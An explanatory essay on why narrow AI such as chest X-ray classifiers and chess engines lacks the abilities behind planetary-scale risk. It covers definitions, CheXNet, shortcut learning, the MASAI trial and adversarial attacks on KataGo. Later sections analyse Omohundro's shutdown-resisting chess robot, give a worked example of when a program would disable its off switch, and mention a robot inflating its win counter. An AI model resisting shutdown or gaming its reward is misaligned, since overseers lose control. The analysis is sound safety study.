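# Narrow AI and general AI: why specialised systems such as medical imaging classifiers do not threaten the planet, and where that reasoning stops

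## What do "narrow AI", "general AI" and "planetary-scale risk" mean?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs one task, or a small family of similar tasks, and has no useful ability outside them. The usual examples are chess engines and programs that check chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. General AI, such as ChatGPT and its rivals, handles many different kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it for.

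Most warnings that AI could kill millions of people or permanently escape human control concern general systems, or future systems that are more general still. These warnings appear to have very little to do with a pneumonia detector, though that depends on what counts as narrow AI and what counts as a threat to the planet. People in the field use "narrow" in several ways.

### How a model comes to do anything

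Most current systems of either kind are built with deep learning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the method in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped shape. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with a number called a weight on each connection between them. Developers train the network on examples. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and after enough repetitions the network has learned patterns that nobody programmed by hand. In an image model, the first layers learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. After training, the network uses its weights to compute outputs from new inputs, a stage called inference.

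A classifier is about the simplest system that can be made this way. It takes an input such as an image and returns a score for each item on a fixed list of labels. If the labels are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", it only ever produces two numbers. To make a foundation model, developers first train a large network on very broad data, billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and then adapt it to particular uses. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Two products that read X-rays may therefore be built on very different models.

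The same authors distinguish a model from a system, which is one or more models plus the parts that make them usable. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and many other parts. Some systems are also agents. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of safety research priorities from an international conference, uses "agent" to mean an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through many steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings (by creating files or doing things on the web, for example) with little or no human oversight.

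### Where the terms came from

The older distinction between weak and strong AI, which the philosopher John Searle drew in 1980, still causes confusion. In weak AI, the computer is a tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes "levels of AGI", quotes Searle's passage but sets the idea of strong AI aside as impractical, because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. Searle's distinction doesn't depend on breadth. By his test, a program that truly understood chess and nothing else would be strong AI, while a chatbot that did every desk job without understanding a word would be weak AI.

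The phrase "narrow AI" came later. Goertzel (2007), a researcher who did much to establish the vocabulary, believed he had picked it up from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil contrasted it with "strong AI", by which he meant AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. "Strong AI" therefore had a second meaning, different from Searle's. According to a summary by Proulx (2007), Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, partly to avoid Searle's term.

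Morris and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could work in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it for a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* contrasts AGI with the specialised areas that occupied nearly all of the field, and the first two it lists are chess-playing and medical diagnosis.

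Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Song and colleagues define it as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Human performance is the standard in each definition. Superintelligence, the next level up, is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

The term "general-purpose AI", now common in law and official reports, does not specify how capable a system must be. Bengio and colleagues use it for any model or system that can do a "variety of tasks" and isn't limited to a single function or field. Their glossary contrasts it with narrow AI, which does "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. Some laws add a numerical test, usually the amount of computation used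 in training. Any AGI would be general-purpose AI, but a general-purpose system can be mediocre at everything it does.

This definition leaves borderline cases, including one in the authors' own table of general-purpose systems. The table lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt such models to several tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and designing small ring-shaped proteins. Morris and colleagues classify an earlier version of AlphaFold as narrow AI. The difference between versions may explain part of the disagreement, but I doubt any fact about AlphaFold would settle the rest, because there is no objective number of tasks that makes a "variety".

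### Breadth is one scale and skill is another

Morris and colleagues built a grid to distinguish the two. Its rows show performance, or how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its columns show generality, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard. A system is given a level in the general column only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. The placements below date from September 2023.

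| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, toxicity detectors | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
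| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Stockfish, a chess engine, is at the bottom left because it has the highest skill and the least breadth. The 2023 chatbots, at the top right, are much broader but less skilled. A system can therefore be highly skilled without being broad, or broad without being highly skilled.

The grid doesn't include an imaging classifier, but one would belong in the narrow column because it does a single, clearly scoped task. Its row depends on how it compares with radiologists. A pneumonia detector that does as well as the typical radiologist is Competent, and one that beats nine in ten of them is Expert. Better training can move it down the rows, but it stays in the narrow column because even a flawless pneumonia detector has no label for a broken rib.

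Current language models are harder to place. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading ones Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests across a range of professional and scientific subjects, but still make mistakes when counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. These models clearly belong in the general column, but their performance level is open to argument, especially since there is no agreed list of tasks for deciding what counts as "most". Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate for that reason.

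Generality is also a matter of degree, which a two-column grid shows only crudely. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat breadth as a yes-or-no property. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, prefer to describe generality as a ladder, and *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, explains the rungs. The first computing devices did one job, such as tabulating a census. General-purpose computers could do a new job with new software instead of a new machine. Machine learning replaced the new software with a new dataset and a learning algorithm. With a pretrained language model, the user can describe the job in plain English instead of supplying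 a dataset. An imaging classifier belongs on the machine-learning rung because teaching it a new disease means collecting a new set of labelled scans.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to measure the breadth of an AI system's abilities. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow their tests from psychology, where researchers have spent a century sorting human mental abilities into groups. Ten domains each count for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Scores varied widely between domains. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term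 memories. GPT-4 also scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as well as for reasoning, vision and hearing.

A chess engine would score close to zero on this test because it can't read the questions. An X-ray classifier would do little better, because the image-recognition items ask about commonplace objects, places and facial expressions. The test gives no extra credit for superhuman chess, which is appropriate if the aim is to measure breadth.

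The totals deserve some suspicion. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that scores 90% on speed gets nine points towards its total even if it retains nothing between sessions. He doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a model could reach 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Their examples are also specific to English, and different graders may reach different scores. A newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), criticises existing efforts more broadly for missing part of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. These problems don't change the ordering that matters here, since it's hard to think of a weighting that would put Stockfish above GPT-5.

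### The objection that nothing is general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the word "general" altogether. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of its four authors. It argues that evolution tuned humans for the tasks that kept them alive, and that humans seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, by wide agreement the best chess player in history, seems good at chess only because other humans are worse. He is bad at it compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult.

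Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits a brain handles only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method works best on every problem. They argue that a system with finite energy will do better on a few tasks than on endlessly many.

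This seems right as a point about universal intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to comparing a chess engine with a chatbot. If we set a pass mark for each task on any long list of tasks that people care about, the engine passes one and the chatbot passes many, so the chatbot is broader. This comparison doesn't require a perfectly general system to exist, just as one stone can be heavier than another without there being a heaviest possible stone. No Free Lunch doesn't undermine the comparison either, because it concerns performance across all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn and interest nobody.

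Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the idea that some systems are broader than others. They want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond those. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. Whatever it is called, such a system would be far broader than Stockfish.

Their paper still offers two useful cautions. A breadth score is only as good as its list of tasks, and a list based on an educated adult's abilities may leave out ones that matter for harm. What a system can quickly learn to do may also matter as much as what it does today, which is why AlphaFold 3 is in the general-purpose table.

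### How much harm counts as planetary

Writers on AI risk usually distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls a risk catastrophic when the harm would be both serious and widespread, such as several million deaths or a severe worldwide upheaval in political and social order. Existential risks are the subset that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would a permanent loss of the ability to steer events. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, so it was a catastrophe by Chin's definition, but it did not destroy humanity's long-term potential.

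Planetary-scale risk here means the risk of an event that kills many millions of people across countries or permanently ends human control of the future. This covers the deadlier catastrophes as well as existential outcomes that need not begin with mass death. The threshold is deliberately high, so it excludes a political or economic breakdown that killed few people, which Chin's definition would include. A faulty diagnostic tool that harmed thousands of patients would be a tragedy, but it would fall far below this threshold.

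Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That suits a report about general-purpose AI, but in a comparison with narrow AI it would exclude specialised systems by definition. A more neutral definition is that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A runaway drone could briefly meet that definition. To count as planetary, the loss of control would have to be permanent and extend to humanity's future as a whole.

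A narrow system can still be dangerous under these definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that could arrive before AGI or after it. One is "pandemic AI", able to engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens. Another is "cyberwarfare AI", able to design and carry out complex campaigns against power grids, financial systems or defence networks. Neither definition requires the system to match an educated adult at anything else.

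## What do a medical imaging classifier and a chess engine actually do?

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) described CheXNet, a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A second version returns a probability for each of 14 findings, including a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and a hernia. CheXNet is old by the standards of AI research, but its design is simple and its makers published the details, so it is a good system to follow from start to finish.

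### One chest X-ray, from pixels to a flag

Before CheXNet processes an X-ray, software shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about 50,000 brightness values, and adjusts those values to a standard range. The network receives only this grid of numbers, not the patient's name, age, symptoms or earlier scans.

The numbers then pass through 121 layers, most of which slide small squares of weights, called filters, across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. If the weights change from positive to negative across the square, the total is large wherever the image changes from light to dark in the same direction. The totals form a new grid showing where the pattern occurs, and the next layer runs its own filters over that grid. The last grids respond to things like the cloudy patches that pneumonia can cause.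 CheXNet started with weights from a network already trained to sort ordinary photographs, and training on X-rays then adjusted them.

The last layer reduces everything to one total for each finding. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts each total x into a probability between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 3 becomes about 0.95. The 14 probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because a patient can have several of these conditions at once, or none.

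Rajpurkar and colleagues also produced a heat map for each finding. They took the grids from the last filtering layer, multiplied each by its weight in the score for that finding, and added the results. The bright areas are the parts of the X-ray that raised the score most, so a radiologist can check whether a high pneumonia score came from the lungs.

In a working product, someone has to pick a probability threshold, say 0.3, and the software flags every scan that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The radiologist then looks at the flagged scan and decides what to do.

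### What the training rewards

CheXNet's training data came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software labelled each X-ray by searching the radiologist's written report for the names of diseases.

The measure of error that training reduces has a name, the loss. For one X-ray and 14 findings, it is:

L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is 1 if the label lists finding i and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the network's probability for that finding. If the label includes pneumonia, the second half of the bracket is zero and the loss for pneumonia is −log pᵢ. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

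The version that detects only pneumonia needed an adjustment because pneumonia was rare in the data. If one scan in a hundred showed it, a network that always output "no" would be right 99% of the time. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore weighted the two kinds of error by how rare each label was. In that example, missing a case of pneumonia would be penalised 99 times as heavily as an equally confident false alarm.

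Neither formula includes the patient's health. A correct answer gets the same score whether the network based it on the lungs or on a corner of the image, which matters a great deal when the system is used at another hospital.

To compare CheXNet with people, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked four Stanford radiologists to label 420 X-rays. There was no independent record of who had pneumonia, so they scored each reader against the others. They used F1, which combines the share of a reader's positive calls that were correct with the share of positive cases that the reader caught. CheXNet scored 0.435, the radiologists averaged 0.387, and the best radiologist scored 0.442. All these scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, which shows how often the experts disagreed. The radiologists also worked without patient histories or side views, both of which they would normally want, so CheXNet matched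 good readers at an artificially restricted version of their task.

CheXNet's weights stay fixed once training ends, and it has no memory between scans, so a patient's first scan doesn't affect the result of a second one the next day. The surrounding software may store the scores in the patient's file, but the network can't read that file. Its only outputs are the scores and the heat map that researchers compute from its inner layers. During training, it can learn visual patterns that happen to differ between hospitals or groups of patients. But it has no representation of a hospital as a workplace, of a patient as a person, or of itself as a program that somebody could switch off, because none of these would have helped to lower the loss.

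### How a chess engine picks a move

Unlike a classifier, a chess engine looks ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish did this when it won a major computer chess championship in 2016. The program starts from the current position, tries each legal move, then each of the opponent's legal replies, and continues until it has a huge tree of possible games.

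At the end of each branch, an evaluation function gives the position a score. In the 2016 version, the function added up features that people had designed, such as the value of the remaining pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its best option. It uses a method called alpha-beta pruning to skip replies that can't change its choice of move. If one move guarantees at least an equal game, and the first reply to another move wins the engine's queen without losing anything in return, the engine can drop that other move without looking at the remaining replies.

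Stockfish also kept searching when a branch ended in the middle of an exchange of pieces, because a player who has just taken a queen may be about to lose one. It had a book of openings and a table of perfect moves for positions with six pieces or fewer (sometimes seven). It examined about 70 million positions per second.

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built a rival called AlphaZero that replaced the handmade evaluation with a neural network. The network receives the board as a stack of 119 small grids. One marks the player's own pawns, for example, and others record earlier positions or whether castling is still possible. The network then estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and assigns a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

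AlphaZero then searches, but more selectively than Stockfish. It follows moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that it has rarely tried. It averages the evaluations along each route, then plays the move it explored most.

The network learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Its loss was:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the result of the game, z, with the network's prediction, v. The second compares the network's initial move probabilities, p, with the moves favoured by the search, π. The third penalises large weights, θ, with a strength set by a constant, c. The network gradually learns to produce immediately the results that the search computed slowly, which improves the next search.

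AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It examined only about 80,000 positions per second.

An engine like this pursues a goal and plans ahead, so it is closer to an agent than CheXNet is. But it can only plan sequences of chess moves. Its search will never include bribing the arbiter or unplugging the opponent's computer, because neither is among the 4,672 options.

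### A general method can produce a narrow system

AlphaZero also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and type of network for all three games, with almost identical settings, but they trained a separate copy for each game from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

In fact, the chess network can't even take in a Go position. It expects a board of 8 by 8 squares, while a Go board has 19 by 19 points. Its outputs all describe ways of moving a chess piece, whereas a Go player needs 362 options, one for placing a stone on each point and one for passing. Resizing the network wouldn't help much either, because its weights hold what it learned about winning at chess. Only the training procedure is general, and people have to run it again for each new game. (Chatbots can play chess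 too, but as one of the many things they do.)

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the complete rules, which it used to simulate the results of its moves, and each game ended with a clear score. Nobody can write down the complete rules of a hospital or an economy, or have a program play either one 44 million times, as AlphaZero played chess. A developer could still apply the same method to a more dangerous problem that does have clear rules and scores, so the harmlessness of a chess engine doesn't extend to everything people might build this way.

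### How well imaging AI works now

CheXNet's test used 420 old images. MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national breast screening programme, gives much better evidence because it followed real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compares AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other and excluded 19 from the analysis.

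According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI product gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The trial mainly measured how many women developed an interval cancer, meaning one that screening misses and that is found before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women each. Chance could easily produce a gap of eleven cases, though some headlines presented it as a 12% cut. The trial formally found only that AI-supported screening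 was "non-inferior", meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

The evidence of benefit was firmer on other measures. Standard screening caught 73.8% of the cancers, and epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that the AI-supported method caught a significantly higher share. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that earlier analyses of the same trial had found 29% more cancers with AI support and a 44% lower reading workload for radiologists. These are impressive results for a system that only scores and marks images, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, so they reflect software and radiologists working together.

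Such products are now common. *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a CNN article by Eadicicco from February 2026, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology. The FDA updated its list on 4 September 2026, and the new version has 1,614 entries, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the advisory firm IntuitionLabs. The agency authorised 335 of these devices in 2025, compared with 42 in the two decades to 2015. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of this year's additions. The FDA warns that its list is incomplete, so the true total is probably higher.

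Nearly all of these are specialised systems. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) noted that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. However, at least one recent imaging product does contain a foundation model.

Authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. Most manufacturers only had to show that their product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. He could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. Trials as large as MASAI are very unusual.

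Radiologists are still busy. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do the job better within five to ten years. He has since said he spoke too broadly. Reading an image for a fixed list of findings is only one part of the job. The specialists who talked to Eadicicco use AI to decide which scans are most urgent, sharpen images and help summarise reports, while doctors still make the diagnoses and examine the patients.

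### When the input differs from the training data

A classifier can score well in tests for the wrong reasons. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from several American hospital systems. The networks often did worse on scans from hospitals that had not supplied training data. They could also recognise very accurately which hospital system a scan came from, partly from the metal markers that staff place beside the patient to show left and right. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network could improve its guesses by recognising the hospital, an example of what researchers call shortcut learning.

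The same thing happened during the pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The scans with and without the disease had often come from different sources. The networks relied partly on text markers and the patient's position, and they were less accurate on scans from new hospitals.

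This happens because the loss function measures only how well the output matches the label, so a metal marker that predicts the label is as good as a cloudy lung. A test on more scans from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut still works there. CheXNet's test had this weakness, since its 420 images came from the same collection as its training data. Eadicicco cites a 2022 MIT study in which AI could accurately predict a person's race from an X-ray, which human radiologists cannot do, so a diagnostic network might also use race as a shortcut. Checking for that requires varied groups of patients, but Lunde found that most studies of authorised devices used small, homogeneous ones.

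Game engines have blind spots of a different kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo, like AlphaZero, had learned by playing against itself. Training the attacking program took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players, but lost to human amateurs.

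The attacking program won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Searching more deeply helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched so deeply that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records. Without any help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

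KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the new version never lost to the original attacker. But after a little more training, the attacker won up to 92% of its games with a slight variation on the old trick. Even after nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the final defender's training computation beat it in 81% of games. A different type of neural network had the same weakness.

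Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only against itself may see too few strange positions to learn how to judge them. Their defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo had plenty of time to search. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible with bigger changes to its design. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed these exploits among the known flaws of superhuman game programs.

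## What would a system need in order to threaten the planet, and what does a specialised one lack?

When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, it loses a game, and when an imaging classifier misreads a scan, a patient may go without treatment. The argument that such systems could never do harm on a planetary scale runs as follows:

1. An AI system could cause a planetary-scale catastrophe in three ways: by escaping human control for good (loss of control), by helping people who want to cause one (deliberate misuse), or by failing at a job on which millions of lives depend (accident).
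2. To escape control for good, a system needs a model of the wider world, long-range planning, a means of acting on the world, a goal that outside events can affect, and the ability to evade correction.
3. X-ray classifiers and chess engines lack most of these, and have the rest only within their own task.
4. To help with mass killing, a system must produce something that a would-be killer can use.
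5. X-ray scores and chess moves are useless for that purpose.
6. To kill millions by accident, a system must make errors that take effect on a huge scale before anybody can stop them.
7. An error in an X-ray score affects one patient, usually after a doctor has looked at the same image, and an error in a chess move affects one game.
8. Therefore neither system can cause a planetary-scale catastrophe.

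Premises 4 to 7, on misuse and accidents, hold for X-ray classifiers and chess programs because of their subject matter and where people use them. These premises would fail for an equally specialised program that designed nerve agents. Only premises 2 and 3, on loss of control, have much to do with narrowness, so any general claim that narrow AI is safe depends on them. Premise 1 covers one system at a time, so it leaves out harm that arises only when many systems interact.

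### What an escape would take

If a system starts to misbehave, its operators will try to correct it, cut its power or delete it, and if they fail, other people will join in. To stay out of control permanently, the system would have to defeat every measure they tried, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or disabling a switch. It would need to predict what they might do, prepare for it well in advance, and have some way of affecting people or machines. It would also need a goal that their actions could help or hinder, since otherwise it would have no reason to respond.

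Most of these abilities also appear in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), in a longer list of areas where general-purpose AI still fell short of human experts. The list includes planning, "world models" that a person continually updates, agency, and self-reference, which is the ability to reason about oneself as part of an environment. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, was estimating how soon general systems would catch up, and he thought known techniques would probably supply nearly all of what was missing. The list is also useful for checking which abilities a specialised system lacks.

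| Ability | X-ray classifier | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the wider world | None; it processes one image at a time | None; it represents only the board and the rules |
| Long-range planning | None | Excellent, but only over sequences of chess moves |
| Means of acting | Produces scores for a fixed list of findings | Produces one legal move |
| Goal that outside events can affect | None once training ends | Only the result of the current game, which moves on the board decide |
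| Ability to evade correction | None | None |

The classifier has none of the five. The chess engine is a better test of the argument because it plans towards a goal of a sort, but more computing power would only let it examine more chess positions.

Computer viruses suggest that some kinds of escape don't require all five abilities. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, points out that software which copies itself across thousands of machines is already hard to shut down. An ordinary virus has no model of the world and makes no plans, because the person who wrote it did the planning. But it keeps using the same tricks while defenders learn and respond, so it can cause great damage without ending human control of the future. The list of five is a reasoned but unproven guess about what a system would need to beat opponents who keep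 adapting.

### The chess robot that resists its off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, one of the best-known papers on AI risk, Omohundro (2008) claimed that unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

The reasoning depends on instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve something else. Someone who wants to become a surgeon has to pass exams, even if exams don't interest them. Some instrumental goals, such as having money or staying alive, help with almost any final goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these convergent.

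Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) applies the idea to a chess robot. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so if its goal is to play and win, almost any future in which it stays on is better by that standard. This reasoning doesn't depend on a fear of death. Faster hardware would improve the robot's play, so it has a reason to get some. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to checkers, because it would then play less chess.

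Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced systems to follow this logic consistently. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up fuel without ever reaching a city it is content to stay in. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can avoid such exploitable preferences only by acting as if it maximises the expected value of some consistent measure of success, called a utility function. Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove its inconsistencies and so come to resemble the ideal agent of economic theory.

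The claim drew angry replies, and Omohundro (2016) restated it as a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if a system's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then the system should try to stay on. He allowed some exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the university research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that the conditional doesn't apply to chess programs. People define the space of possibilities that a chess program searches, and its goal has meaning only inside that space, so more computing power can't lead it to a tactic outside. The post responds to the objection that somebody might widen the space by saying that this assumes what it needs to prove. It gives the example of a military drone that can already identify and kill people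 when it is taught chess, and says that nobody should be surprised if that drone kills its opponent.

The two sides are mostly describing different machines. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world, and he assumed that it could predict at least some of their effects. Stockfish neither acts in the world nor predicts the effects of such actions, so his conclusion doesn't apply to it. The blog post is right about Stockfish, but its argument gives little reassurance about a system that can run any command on a computer, because people have already widened that system's search space.

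### Adding an off switch to a chess program

Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has four main parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy collects the most reward on average.

For a chess engine, the states are positions and the actions are moves. Let a win be worth 1 and anything else 0. The value of a move is then

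Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where s is the current position, a is the move, T is the probability that the next position will be s′, and V(s′) is the chance of winning from there. Say the best move available gives a 60% chance of winning and the next best gives 50%.

Now suppose the operator is about to toss a coin and pull the plug if it lands heads. The engine's calculation doesn't change, because there is no "off" state for T to assign a probability to, and so no term in the sum depends on the plug. The best move is still worth 0.60, and the engine plays it.

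A designer could add an "off" state worth 0 and tell the program about the coin. The best move would then be worth 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 and the next best 0.25. The program now represents the shutdown, but it still chooses the same move, because the chance of a shutdown is the same whichever move it makes.

Next, the designer gives the program a robot arm and a new action, "disable the switch". Using the arm takes time off the clock, so the chance of winning drops from 60% to 55%. The program should disable the switch, because 0.55 is better than 0.30. It should do so whenever the chance of a shutdown exceeds about 8%.

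The result reverses if the reward for an interrupted game equals the chance of winning at the moment of interruption. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.60 again, and disabling it is still worth 0.55.

| What the model contains | Value of playing the best move | Value of disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and moves only | 0.60 | No such action |
| An "off" state worth 0 | 0.30 | No such action |
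| The same, plus an action that disables the switch | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| The same action, but an interrupted game keeps its expected value | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Omohundro's claim holds only if the machine's model includes its own shutdown, some available action makes that shutdown less likely, and the shutdown reduces the reward. The machine must also plan well enough to connect these three conditions. If switching the machine off can only prevent future games, its goal must count those games too. Omohundro's robot counts games over its whole future, but AlphaZero's training score covered only the game in progress.

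The wording of the goal matters even for a robot with all of this. In his talk, Omohundro considers a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly and never play chess again.

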